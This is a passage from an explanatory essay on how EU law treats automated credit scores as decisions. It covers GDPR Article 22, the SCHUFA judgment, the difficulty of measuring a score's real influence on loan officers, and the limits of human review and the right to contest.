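Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail, because under the Act, providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on how providers manage quality, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

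### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it much less safe for a bank to assume that it avoids this rule by having an employee sign off on every loan.

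A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused almost every applicant whose score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA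 had calculated it.

The judgment's reasoning is narrower than Barot's summary suggests. The court considered how the score influenced the outcome. It did not assess how employees reviewed applications, so it did not describe what would make a review adequate.

A score's influence is also hard to establish from a bank's records. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 980 of them from the file alone, the score hardly mattered. If they would have refused 600, the score changed the outcome in hundreds of cases. The refusal rate is the same either way. To find out which is true, the bank would have to hide the score from some officers, or have officers record a decision before seeing it. The ruling does not require a bank to do either.

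A bank might instead encourage its officers to overrule low scores more often, so that the score no longer appears decisive. Like Holstein and colleagues' bonus for independence, this could produce overrides that look like careful review but don't improve lending decisions.

German courts have not settled on a test. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, written two years after the ruling, describes their judgments as "at times divergent". Regulators have begun to apply the ruling anyway. datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Austria's data-protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant without their consent if a company would use the score for an automated decision.

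Where a score does count as a decision, it is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires it, or national or EU law authorises it. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Germany planned to introduce its first comprehensive statute on scoring in November 2026, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the country's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv).

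The right to contest lets the applicant start a second round. This can bring in information that neither the model nor the officer had, such as proof that a debt on the file belongs to someone else. In the apartment experiment, new information improved people's estimates far more than rereading did. But to challenge a score, an applicant needs to know what lowered it. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a later judgment in which the administrative court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights had produced a consumer's score of 85.96%.

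The GDPR does not specify whether the officer who refused the loan may also handle the complaint, or whether the reviewer should see the score and the refusal before reading the applicant's evidence. A reviewer who sees them first is reconsidering in the score-first order, with a colleague's decision as a second anchor. People who receive a loan have no reason to complain, so this kind of review will never find the borrowers whom the model wrongly rated as safe.
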